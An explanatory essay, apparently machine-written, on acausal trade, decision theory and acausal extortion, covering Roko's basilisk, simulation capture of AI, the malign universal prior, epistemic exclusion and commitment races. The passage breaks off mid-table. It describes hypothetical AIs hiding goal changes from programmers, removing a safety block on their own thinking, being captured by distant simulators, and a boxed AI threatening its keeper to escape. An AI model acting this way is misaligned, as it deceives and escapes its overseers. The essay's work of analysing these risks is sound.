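# The risks of acausal trade, and whether imagining distant agents can bind you to harmful commitments

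## What acausal trade is, and four ways an agent could be locked in

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who have no contact with each other. Each side does something the other values because it infers that the other is doing the same, though neither can check whether the other did its part. The agents might live at different times or too far apart for light to travel between them, or one might be only a hypothetical agent that the other has reasoned about. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice. Much of the discussion took place from 2009 onwards on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence.

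If a distant mind can offer a benefit in this way, it can in principle also make a threat. Some writers conclude that thinking about a particular distant mind is risky, because doing so may give that mind leverage over the thinker or push the thinker into a commitment too early. Others deny that distant minds have any such leverage over humans. Both positions depend on how an inference about someone else's choice could give an agent a reason to act. The simplest case involves an exact copy of the agent.

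### Choosing against a copy

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. They are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, each cares only about her own money, and both know they reason the same way.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
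| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

Causal decision theory ranks actions by their effects, holding fixed everything the agent cannot affect. The agent's choice has no effect on her twin's, so however likely she thinks the twin is to cooperate, defecting earns her $1,000 more, and she defects. The twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. The agent's cooperation is conclusive evidence that her twin cooperates too, so she cooperates, because she can expect $1,000,000 if she does and $1,000 if she defects.

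The copy does not have to be perfect. Suppose the twin makes the same choice as the agent with probability r. Cooperating is then worth r × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Cooperating is worth more when r exceeds 50.05%. The threshold is this low because defecting adds only $1,000. If it added $500,000, r would have to exceed 75%.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, replaces the twin with a predictor. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 99% of the time and has already filled the boxes. An evidential agent takes only the closed box, because she expects $990,000 from doing so and $11,000 from taking both. A causal agent takes both, because his choice can't change what is already in the closed box.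 David Lewis showed in 1979 that Newcomb's problem and the twin problem have the same structure. Two agents' choices can be correlated either because the agents are alike, as with the twin, or because one models the other, as with the predictor. Acausal trade needs at least one of these kinds of correlation.

Evidential reasoning exposes an agent to a kind of extortion. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, paying would be good news, because it would mean the house is sound. The evidential agent therefore pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there are termites.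 Anyone who can predict her and arrange for payment to count as good news can repeatedly take money from her this way.

### Functional and updateless agents

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory to preserve cooperation between twins without recommending the termite payment. A functional agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function. She asks which output leads to the best result, given that anything else computing the same function must return the same output. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a twin or a predictor with an accurate model of the agent computes the same function she does, but termites do not. The functional agent therefore cooperates with her twin, takes one box and refuses to pay when she receives the letter.

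Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai described the agent as an algorithm whose input is everything it remembers and perceives. The algorithm considers all the possible worlds it cares about, including those its observations seem to rule out. It finds the places where it would receive that input and returns the output that does best across all of those worlds. In effect, the agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows.

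*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) describes a puzzle in which Omega, an honest being that can predict people's choices, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if you would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Now that the coin has landed tails, paying simply loses $100. Causal and evidential agents therefore refuse, although the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy that was best before the toss.

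### A small trade, with numbers

In his essay *The Hour I First Believed*, Scott Alexander imagines a bargain between two superintelligences in separate universes, one that wants to protect sentient beings and one that wants paperclips. The paperclip-maker spares a small civilisation in its own universe, and in return the protector turns an uninhabited star into paperclips.

The same bargain works for two civilisations, here called the Protectors and the Makers. Each can give up 1 unit to do the other a favour worth 10. If both deliver, each gains 9. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so a causal agent keeps its unit.

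Suppose the Protectors put the chance that the Makers spare the planet at 60% if they themselves make the paperclips, and at 30% if they do not. Making paperclips is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 and withholding them is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the Protectors should make them. If the chance is 60% either way, the figures are 5 and 6, and they should withhold. However generous the Makers are, the Protectors should make paperclips only if the gap between the two chances exceeds 10 percentage points, the cost divided by the benefit. The required gap is larger if the Makers might not exist. If the Protectors think there is a one-in-five chance that the Makers exist, the gap must exceed 50 points, and below one in ten no gap is large enough.

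To trade, the Protectors need some confidence that the Makers exist, have resources to spare and want paperclips. They also have to think that the Makers are reasoning about beings like the Protectors, can work out what such beings value, and will keep their side of the trade. Most importantly, they must believe that the Makers' choice varies with their own. An evidential agent needs only a correlation between the two choices, whereas a functional agent needs both to depend on the same reasoning. The Makers need matching beliefs about the Protectors.

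Alexander assumes the link by giving each party a perfect simulation of the other's brain, so each can propose terms to the simulation and see whether the other would accept. Agents without such simulations would have to rely on a rougher similarity to each other, or on the large number of agents whose decisions correlate with theirs. Evidential cooperation in large worlds relies on the latter, and argues for promoting the values of very many correlated agents at once.

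### From trade to extortion

Suppose the Makers now threaten the Protectors instead of doing them a favour. Unless the Protectors make paperclips, the Makers will do something the Protectors hate, which would leave the Protectors worse off by 20 and the Makers worse off by 2.

| Outcome | Protectors | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side acts | 0 | 0 |
| Trade, both deliver | +9 | +9 |
| Extortion, Protectors comply | −1 | +10 |
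| Extortion, Protectors refuse and Makers follow through | −20 | −2 |

Trade leaves both sides better off than if they had never thought of each other, while extortion leaves the Protectors worse off whether they comply or suffer the penalty. Both rely on the same inference about the other side's choice, so an agent open to one may be open to the other.

Extortion also depends on the victim's policy in a way that trade does not. If the Makers' policy is to threaten and then punish refusal, they profit only when the chance of compliance exceeds one in six. If the Protectors reliably refuse, the Makers lose 2 and gain nothing. The Makers also have little reason to follow through, since by then the punishment can no longer influence anyone.

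Yudkowsky and Soares describe an ordinary blackmail of this kind. A blackmailer writes a program that, once running, will publish a secret and cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each unless the victim wires her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Causal and evidential agents pay once the blackmail letter arrives, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, so they get blackmailed. A functional agent refuses, so an accurate blackmailer leaves it alone. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, which is still better than paying $1,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, the functional agent would pay.

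In acausal extortion, the blackmailer sends no letter, which reverses part of the ranking. A causal agent is an easy target for the blackmailer with the program, but it has no reason to comply with a counterparty it can neither hear from nor affect, because complying would not cause the threat to lapse. The agents at risk are those that treat a correlation between their choices and another agent's as a reason to act. The best-known supposed example, Roko's basilisk, involves a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it.

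### Four meanings of lock-in

People who worry about such threats often say that an agent could become locked in to a course of action that it would reject on fuller reflection, but they do not all mean the same thing by "locked in".

Lock-in by theory happens when an agent accepts a decision theory on which it ought to honour a deal it never made. The standard case is counterfactual mugging. In the replies to *Counterfactual Mugging* on LessWrong, one commenter adopted the rule of taking any action to which his past self would have precommitted. Another asked, "why stick with an agreement you never made?" Others proposed a version in which Omega wants you to murder fifteen people, but might have explained how to build a friendly artificial intelligence if the coin had landed differently. An agent who applies the rule without limit seems obliged to consider the murders. *Reframing LessWrong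 style decision theory as commitment* describes these theories as ways of cooperating with one's past self, which makes the obligation look more like keeping a promise. Either way, the agent is bound only as long as it accepts the theory.

Lock-in by precommitment is harder to escape. The agent fixes a future choice in advance, through a contract, a device or a change to its own code, so a better argument found later makes no difference. Causal agents do this too. A causal agent would bind itself to take one box if it could do so before the predictor made her prediction, because the commitment would cause the box to be full. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* warns that AI systems whose later choices conflict with their earlier plans have an incentive to modify themselves, and calls such modification inherently risky. Part of the risk is binding oneself to the wrong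 thing. One commenter invented "No-mega", a being that gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused to pay Omega, so anyone already bound to pay Omega loses that money. The pressure to bind oneself early despite this risk drives a commitment race.

An agent can also be locked in by coming to believe that it may be in a simulation. *The Hour I First Believed* uses the name "simulation capture" for an idea from Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI confined to a box tells its keeper that it is running a million conscious copies of him, all hearing this same message, and that it will torture the copies unless he lets it out. If he believes it, his chance of being the original is one in 1,000,001. This lock-in by captured belief needs no unusual decision theory, because for a copy the torture is an ordinary causal consequence of refusing. But it depends on how far the keeper believes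 the AI. If he gives its story a 1% chance of being true, he should, on the simplest way of counting, put his chance of being a copy at just under 1%. The AI in Armstrong's scenario can at least state its threat, whereas a person who imagines a distant simulator has to supply both the threat and the evidence for it.

Lock-in by fixation is psychological. Someone cannot stop thinking about an imagined mind, becomes frightened or enthralled, and acts on it. This can happen even if the imagined mind doesn't exist and no decision theory endorses what the person does. *The Hour I First Believed* opens with a half-joking warning that reading it may increase God's ability to blackmail the reader. A reader who took that seriously could be harmed even if every argument in the essay were unsound.

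Disputes about the danger often depend on which kind of lock-in is meant. A proof that distant minds gain nothing by threatening humans would remove the main basis for lock-in by theory, but it would do little to help a person who already lies awake worrying about those minds. Someone who warns against precommitting too early may have no objection to thinking about distant minds.

### Objections to non-causal reasoning

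Many philosophers reject the reasoning behind acausal trade. The traditional complaint about Newcomb's problem is that the predictor rewards irrationality, because it chooses to enrich people who leave money behind by taking only one box. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what an agent will do, not to how she decides, so an agent who follows causal decision theory could have had the money by predictably taking one box.

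The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of their paper, sets out a fuller case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you will never face such a choice again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse on the ground that people who refuse seldom receive threats. You have already received one, and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

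The claim that functional agents do better also depends on counting the threats they never receive, because among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay fare better. Even with those threats counted, functional agents would do worse in a world that contained someone set on punishing them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their claim covers only "fair" problems, in which outcomes depend on behaviour in the dilemma at hand, though they admit that they have no precise definition of fairness. Schwarz gives another case, in which a man knows that having children would make him miserable and has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against children, the man would probably not exist. Because he values existing, the theory recommends that he have children despite the misery.

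A more technical difficulty is that a functional agent has to imagine a mathematical function returning an output that it does not return, which is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 equals something other than 7336. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so it is unclear which consequences the agent should draw. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of this reasoning the main drawback of their theory relative to causal decision theory. Dai's agent depends on a similar unexplained faculty, which he called a "mathematical intuition subroutine". An updateless agent also needs to know which earlier standpoint to judge its policies from. It could use the moment before the coin toss or a state of knowing almost nothing, and the choice may change what it is obliged to do.

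Schwarz also thinks much of the benefit is available without a new decision theory. In his version of the twin dilemma, two prisoners get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Causal agents who care only about themselves confess. If each cares about the other's sentence as much as her own, silence is the better choice on causal grounds. Likewise, someone proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to paying will resist blackmail.

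A reader who agrees with Schwarz will see no reason to enter the bargain between the Protectors and the Makers, and will consider lock-in by theory simply a mistake. Precommitment still has some force for this reader when the counterparty is in the future, because what people do now can affect what a later mind learns about them. Captured belief and fixation do not depend on the dispute.

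## The case for not modelling particular distant minds

A threat can only influence someone who can foresee it. On this view, a person is safe from a distant agent's threats until she begins to model it. Modelling a particular mind might give that mind a reason to make threats, distort her idea of whom she is dealing with, or, if she takes simulations seriously, change her beliefs about where she is.

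### Roko's argument

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted the argument that became Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. It concerned an AI built to carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if their values were allowed to develop. The Alignment Forum's entry on the basilisk quotes part of the post. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument is:

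1. A very powerful AI that serves humanity's extrapolated values may one day exist.
2. Because it could prevent great harm, it will want to have existed as early as possible.
3. People alive now can help by giving money to reduce existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival.
4. The AI does not reason causally. It will adopt a policy of punishing people who could have given everything and did not, if such a policy would have led people to give more.
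5. The policy can influence only people who foresee it. Someone who has imagined the AI in enough detail has a rough copy of its reasoning in her head, so her decision depends on what it would do. Someone who has never imagined it will decide the same way whatever its policy is.
6. The AI will therefore punish the people who imagined it and held back.

The fifth premise makes imagining the AI dangerous. If the same person had never thought of it, the AI would have gained nothing by punishing her. The quoted passage describes a broader threat, against all potential donors who knew about existential risks and gave less than their whole disposable income. But Roko also claimed that the AI would particularly target people who had thought about the argument, because they had a better chance of simulating its source code. He concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind.

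The Alignment Forum restates the mechanism with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives first and knows Bob's source code exactly. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. If Bob reasoned causally, Alice would see from his code that he would never spend resources trying to influence a decision she had already made, so she could ignore him. If he treats his choice as correlated with hers, his threat is effective before he exists, because she knows his code.

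The earlier extortion example shows how ignorance can remove an AI's incentive to threaten someone. Suppose the AI gains 10 if its target donates and loses 2 if it has to punish. Someone who has imagined the AI would donate with a probability of 40% if it has a policy of punishing, and 10% if it does not. On average, the policy gains the AI 3 (30% of 10) and loses it 1.2 (60% of 2), for a net gain of 1.8. Someone who has never imagined the AI donates with a probability of 10% either way, so the policy gains it nothing and loses it 1.8 on average (90% of 2).

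Firm refusal protects someone as well as ignorance does, because the AI does equally badly if she has imagined it but does not change her behaviour. Yudkowsky recommended both in his reply to Roko. He wrote that people should accept beneficial acausal trades and ignore acausal blackmail, and that until someone could formally prove this policy works, they should also avoid thinking about distant blackmailers in "sufficient detail" to give them a motive.

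How much detail is enough matters a great deal. Alice has Bob's complete source code, whereas someone who has read about the basilisk has only a few sentences describing a machine that nobody has designed. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. If he is right, the fifth premise is false of humans, though it could still be true of an AI that can model other minds accurately. In either case, a threatener might not follow through.

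### Choosing whom to imagine

Anyone who imagines a trade has to choose its terms, and in doing so partly chooses the counterparty. A person who imagines exchanging paperclips for a spared planet is considering only the distant agents that would accept that exchange. Likewise, a person who dwells on a cruel bargain has partly chosen a cruel counterparty.

This narrowing does not by itself connect her to anyone. Suppose there is one distant civilisation, with a 0.5% chance of being the kind that would accept the paperclip deal. Once she has settled on the deal, her imagined counterparty is certain to accept it, because she has defined it that way. The chance that the real civilisation is that kind is still 0.5%, far below the 10% that the Protectors needed before any trade was worth making.

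A job advertisement also narrows the field, but it does so because people read it and the unsuitable ones stay away. Nobody reads an imagined offer, so selecting a distant agent by imagining it creates no bond unless that agent already models her and can predict which offers she will imagine. Such an agent could exploit her habit of picturing threatening minds and obeying them, and she would then be in Alice's position.

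Imagining a distant agent cannot show a person what distant minds want, just as imagining someone who knows the millionth digit of pi does not reveal the digit unless the person imagining does the calculation. If she imagines minds in proportion to how likely she already thinks they are, their demands reflect what she already believed, and any other proportion misleads her. She may still discover consequences of her beliefs that she had missed, but she does so by ordinary reasoning, and her conclusions are only as good as her starting assumptions.

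A biased sample of imagined agents can still lead someone to make a harmful choice. Suppose she imagines an agent that has a one-in-10,000 chance of existing and will make her lose 1,000,000 units if she disobeys. Her expected loss from disobeying is 100 units, so obeying looks worthwhile if she would lose less than that by doing so. Another agent, equally likely to exist, might impose the same loss on people who obey, which would cancel her reason to obey. If she has thought only of the first agent, she obeys anyway. She could avoid this mistake by imagining both agents or neither.

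### Four hazards for an AI

Yudkowsky later applied the same caution to machines in his writing for Arbital, a website that explained problems in AI alignment. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* describes four things that could go wrong if an AI modelled alien civilisations containing superintelligences.

If an AI models a hostile superintelligence in enough detail, the model is itself a hostile superintelligence running inside the AI, and it might break out. The AI might also come to believe it is in a simulation, where the true causes of its experiences are whatever the simulator wants them to be. It might give in to extortion if it predicts that a paperclip-maximiser will do something terrible unless the AI rewrites its own goals in favour of paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. Finally, a model of an alien civilisation might contain sapient beings whom the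 AI harms by running or deleting the model, which Yudkowsky calls mindcrime.

Unlike extortion, escape and mindcrime could result from running the model regardless of which decision theory the AI used. According to the page, an agent is safe from all of these dangers to the extent that it cannot model a dangerous mind or consider such decision theories. This fits Yudkowsky's view that humans know too little to be blackmailed.

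Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied beneath the page that he found the escape scenario "really unconcerning". He thought it would matter only if humans were developing AI so slowly that having a machine speculate about aliens was a much better route to powerful AI. A system with that much computing power would also be thinking about how to think, so its designers would need it to judge its own robustness accurately, a problem they have to solve anyway. He added that AI researchers would dismiss the concern as crazy, and that raising it could discredit better-founded warnings.

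Yudkowsky answered that he had a particular design in mind, an AI with great cognitive power whose preferences keep it from using more than a fraction of that power. If such a system thinks deeply about hostile superintelligences, it may end up containing something smaller than itself that lacks that restraint. He agreed that he would not put this high on a list of problems to explain to sceptics.

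### Capturing an AI's beliefs with copies

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* explains the simulation hazard. Suppose programmers build an AI to do what they really want, and it identifies them as whoever is causing the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence then runs many copies of this AI and gives them the same keystrokes. The AI on Earth cannot tell whether it is one of the copies, so it concludes that the superintelligence is the most probable cause of its keystrokes. It now does what the superintelligence wants, although it has received no threat and its goals have not changed.

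The superintelligence has no direct contact with the AI on Earth. The harm comes from the AI modelling the superintelligence and predicting that it would run copies of the AI to influence how AIs like it behave. The superintelligence has a large incentive to do this, because it would use little computing power and might gain control over everything the AI would otherwise have shaped for humanity. It would gain even more if it could make the AI expect the copies without running any.

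Arbital lists three conditions for the attack to work. The AI must reason about the causes of its sense data. It must think that distant superintelligences probably use decision theories that respond to logical correlations, and that they care what happens in our part of the universe. Its preferences must also be open to manipulation through its beliefs about its environment. Rolf Nelson had earlier suggested using the same technique for good, by having a friendly AI simulate a hostile one to influence it.

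The simulator can also add a threat. With 999 indistinguishable copies and one original, each should put its chance of being a copy at 99.9%. Suppose a copy loses L if it refuses to concede and nothing if it concedes, while the original gives up G if it concedes. The agent concedes if 0.999 × L is greater than 0.001 × G. If G is 1,000,000, a threatened loss of just over 1,001 is enough.

These figures are for an agent that is certain the copies exist. If the agent thinks there is only a 1% chance that the simulator exists, the result depends on how the agent counts observers.

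| Belief about the simulator | Chance of being a copy | Threatened loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to be running 999 copies | 99.9% | 0.001 × G |
| 1% likely, no extra weight for copies | 1.0% | 99 × G |
| 1% likely, extra weight for copies | 90.9% | 0.1 × G |

Without extra weight, the chance of being a copy is just under 1%, as it was for the keeper in Armstrong's scenario. The other rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the number of observers it puts in the agent's position. This gives the simulator hypothesis a weight of 10 (1% of 1,000 observers) and the hypothesis with only the original a weight of 0.99. Copies account for 9.99 of the total 10.99, so the chance of being a copy is 90.9%. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right, and an AI that used the second would concede to a threat roughly a thousand times smaller than an AI that used the first.

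Christiano objected that an AI with such beliefs would be failing to learn. If it is 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation, it could make tens of thousands of errors, but after wrongly predicting a hundred times that the simulators would intervene, it should conclude that it isn't in one. He blamed the assumption that an observer is equally likely to be any of the observers in its position. He thought an AI that made only a few such errors would be a milder problem, because engineers could limit the total damage by correcting them. Even then, the engineers would have to make sure that a few errors could not be catastrophic, since every prediction system might make them at once and continue until a human intervened.

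Yudkowsky questioned whether the belief was an error. If the AI can be captured only when it correctly predicts that distant superintelligences are running millions of copies of it, those superintelligences have a reason to run the copies, and simulating an early AI would take them very little computing power. Most agents with the AI's experiences would then be copies, and would be right to think so. A correction process that removes only false beliefs would not remove this one.

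The dispute depends partly on when the AI expects the simulator to act. Suppose the AI starts out 99.9% sure that it is simulated, and thinks a simulator would visibly intervene in half of all tests. Ten uneventful tests reduce its confidence to about 49%, and twenty reduce it to less than 0.1%. If it expects the simulator to wait for a single decisive moment, uneventful tests before then don't change its confidence. Christiano's objection is therefore strong against simulators that the AI expects to interfere often, but much weaker against ones it expects to wait. Arbital recommends being wary of designs in which a change of belief about the environment alone could cause a catastrophe.

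### The malign universal prior

Christiano also produced the best-known theoretical version of the problem. He argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior, an idealised starting point for prediction, is "malign" because it gives influence to agents with their own goals.

The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, assigns each string of symbols a probability equal to the total weight of all the computer programs that print it. A program n bits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves the weight. To predict what comes after 0101, one compares the totals for 01010 and 01011. Running time does not affect a program's weight, so a short program that simulates a universe for billions of years can outweigh a longer program that finishes at once.

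Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) uses the example of predicting what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and her surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and print their predictions. If that universe has simpler laws than ours, this program might be among the shortest. Its inhabitants could work out that predictors elsewhere give weight to their world. They would predict accurately to keep that weight, then distort a prediction when an important decision depended on it.

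Xu estimates that 16 bytes might specify such a universe in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules, and considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range. This is small compared with the million bytes it might take to describe the observations a predictor would have made before an important decision. The inhabitants can also specialise by caring only about the one universe in a million to a billion whose version of the prior favours them, and only about the one decision in 1,000 that matters. Their influence there then grows by a factor of a billion to a trillion, which has the same effect as shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

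One objection is that civilisations with different goals would cancel each other out. Xu replies that the simplest one may dominate, because a program's weight falls steeply with its length. A hundred equally powerful civilisations could also take turns, each exerting influence with 1% probability, or form a coalition through acausal trade. A second objection is that a predictor that turns malign must be more complicated than one that stays honest. Xu replies that the program doesn't need to specify the betrayal, because its inhabitants choose it.

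nostalgebraist's *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a more basic difficulty. No computer program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program cannot simulate anyone who is using it. At most they can study users of some computable approximation, and it isn't clear that influence over the approximation carries over to the prior itself. They also face a problem of speed. If the procedure they are studying runs their own world among its programs, their simulation always lags behind, and the moment they hoped to influence may already be in their past. They would also have to guess which part of their world the program prints, because nothing they observe would tell them.

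One commenter replied that exact simulation is unnecessary. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will win its trust, and exploit that, without building a copy of the government. This is a fair answer for crude influence, but steering a particular decision requires much more precise knowledge of the user's world.

The prior has known flaws apart from malign agents. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that it depends on an arbitrary choice of universal Turing machine, which fixes how long each program is, and that it cannot be computed. Defenders reply that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulates, and that computable approximations exist. The paper argues that these replies are in tension.

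Cole Wyeth once thought that if the universal prior gave simulators significant weight, people should too, so there was no attack to worry about. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) he partly gives this up. The prior does not assume that a computer inside the universe is running the prediction. It therefore assigns a low probability to the point of view from which it is used, and simulators who care about decision-makers would help to explain that point of view. But those simulators would need to live in a simple universe, evolve fairly early, have vast computing power and care a great deal about other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice".

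Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's post, argued that the danger extends well beyond this prior to any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses directly describe its own observations, rather than a world that contains it. She reasoned that such a reasoner has to explain why it is this particular observer, and a simulator that focuses on that observer offers a short explanation. A commenter replied that no argument about the distribution of universes would persuade him to stab his family. Kosoy answered that people already do counterintuitive things because they believe gods will send them to heaven or hell.

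David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* doesn't use the prior. In its example, humanity asks an honest Oracle, an AI that only makes predictions, whether its president will later approve of going to war with aliens or of giving in to their demands. War is the better choice by any normal calculation. But the Oracle concludes that it is probably in one of many simulations that take little compute to run, and that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens'. It expects the simulators to show a satisfied president if humanity gives in, so it predicts that giving in will work out better.

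Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking for probabilities without considering the stakes. If the right choice matters a million times more in the real world than in a simulation, the real world should outweigh the simulation by about a thousand to one, even for someone who is 99.9% sure of being simulated. He therefore recommends living much as one would have anyway. This works when the copies have little at stake, but not against a simulator that can threaten a large enough loss, because the inequality for the 999 copies already accounts for the stakes. Matolcsi also admits that he has no good answer for people who care only about themselves.

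Given these objections, the universal prior is unlikely to lead to the capture of any system that people actually build. Kosoy's and Matolcsi's versions are harder to dismiss because they require only a capable reasoner that takes simulation arguments at face value. But one commenter on nostalgebraist's post expected an AI developed from a language model to disregard such universes, as people do.

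### Keeping the subject out of an AI's thoughts

A person who accepts the case can avoid the subject. For machines, Yudkowsky's Arbital page proposes designing the first advanced AI so that it "just does not think about aliens, period". He makes an exception for a fully autonomous AI trusted to act on its own judgment. No known task requires a more limited AI to think about distant superintelligences, so in principle it would lose nothing useful by avoiding the subject.

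Avoiding the subject is difficult because a capable AI would normally come across it while thinking about something else. For instance, it might consider what advanced civilisations do while trying to explain why humans have seen no signs of alien life. Designers would have to stop it from following a line of thought that helps it understand the world.

Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* defines the term as a limit that stops an AI from modelling some part of reality, or from wanting to. It says nobody has investigated how to build one that would survive the AI's reflection on its own design. Excluding one part of reality is difficult because facts are so closely connected. Suppose an AI must not model your basement but must predict everything else about your house. To explain the water bill and the noises under the floor, it may construct what is effectively a model of the basement under another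 name. Similarly, a mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime has to avoid adding up its digits or noticing that 3 times 111 is 333. The page suggests that an imperfect exclusion might be good enough, because the practical aim is to prevent detailed models of dangerous minds.

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes how an AI could notice an imperfect block on thinking about distant superintelligences and remove it. In its example, an AI slightly more intelligent than its creators has good reason to check that the people instructing it are who they seem to be. While checking, it notices that its thinking stalls whenever it tries to relate distant superintelligences to its own values. Its creators probably installed the block to protect it, but an alien superintelligence that had already captured it might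 have installed the same block to avoid discovery. The AI removes the block to rule this out.

The essay admits that this is a single scenario, open to many objections. One is that the AI must be able to think about alien superintelligences to suspect them, so a complete exclusion would also prevent the suspicion. The scenario is a problem for partial exclusions, which are the only kind anyone has much hope of building. The author would rather give the AI sound defences against distant minds, but has no idea how.

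A milder proposal, from the discussion of Kosoy's review, is to make the AI averse to rethinking the nature of its world because of simulation arguments, and to have it stop and ask a human whenever a plan seems good in some ways and aversive in others. Kosoy objected to a similar scheme because an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never do anything. If it tolerated small conflicts, the safeguard wouldn't block the simulation hypotheses, because they would seem astronomically more probable than the truth to the kind of reasoner she describes.

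Christiano thought it "pretty futile" to try to keep sophisticated AI systems from considering scenarios that humans can already imagine, and had more hope of preventing the harm by straightforward means. Relying on such a block is also risky, because an AI that gets past it will begin modelling distant minds when it is more capable than its designers, who will never have tested how it behaves when it does so.

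## The case that agents will commit before they understand

If the other side knows that an agent has already fixed its response to a threat, the agent is as well protected as one that has never heard of the threat. It can also make demands of its own, which the other side then has to take as given. An agent that sees this has a reason to commit while it still knows very little.

The best-known statement of the argument is *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher. He argues that certain agents will want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can end in disaster for everyone involved.

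### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo calls these agents consequentialists, using the word more narrowly than philosophers usually do. He means agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. A consequentialist gives in if that is the best option, even if someone maliciously made it so. An agent that would rather suffer a loss than reward such behaviour is not a consequentialist in this sense.

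Consequentialists, he says, are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to yield without retaliating, and they yield to credible threats themselves. Concern for reputation usually restrains them. A child who looks only at consequences will still refuse to give a bully his lunch money if giving in would invite more bullying. But if the stakes are high enough, or few others will learn what he did, reputation no longer gives him enough reason to resist.

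When two such agents meet, whichever commits first can largely control the other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, she can't swerve, so the other driver has to. Similarly, if one agent has committed to rejecting any share below nine-tenths of a pie, a consequentialist can only choose between a tenth and nothing. A potential victim can also commit first, if she resolves never to give in and does so before the bully makes a threat.

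An agent gains by committing first only when it likes the other side's best response. This condition holds in Chicken, in bargaining over a surplus and in extortion. It fails in rock-paper-scissors, where the player who moves second wins, and in war it helps to know the enemy's plan while hiding one's own.

Kokotajlo thinks that committing first can benefit an agent even when the same agents meet repeatedly. He cites the folk theorem, a result in game theory that almost any arrangement can be stable between players who keep meeting, if each expects the other to punish departures from it. He later explained that the theorem doesn't prove his point but suggests how committing first could work. If both players start out assuming that player 1 will punish any departure from player 1's favourite arrangement, they will settle on it. Player 1 could create that assumption by committing early and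 credibly.

### Earlier in thought, not in time

Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean that an agent commits before learning what the other has committed to, regardless of which one commits earlier by the clock. Each agent learns about the other along its own subjective timeline, and a consequentialist yields to whatever commitments it has learned about so far.

Suppose the Protectors live a million years before the Makers. If the Protectors work out what the Makers will demand and then decide how to respond, they have moved second, even though the Makers do not exist yet. They avoid moving second if they fix their response without having thought about the Makers at all. If the Makers also fix their demands without thinking about the Protectors, both sides have committed in ignorance of each other.

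Knowledge can therefore be a disadvantage. One reader of the post argued that the agents were really racing to understand, and that the more powerful agent would usually win. Kokotajlo replied with an example in which an ignorant agent commits to war unless the other agent accepts a plan that benefits the ignorant one. A better-informed agent foresees this commitment and, if it is a coward, accepts the plan.

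### Committing blind in Chicken

The example payoffs in the table show when a driver does better by committing without looking. The first figure in each pair is the payoff to the driver whose choice is on the left.

| | Other driver yields | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
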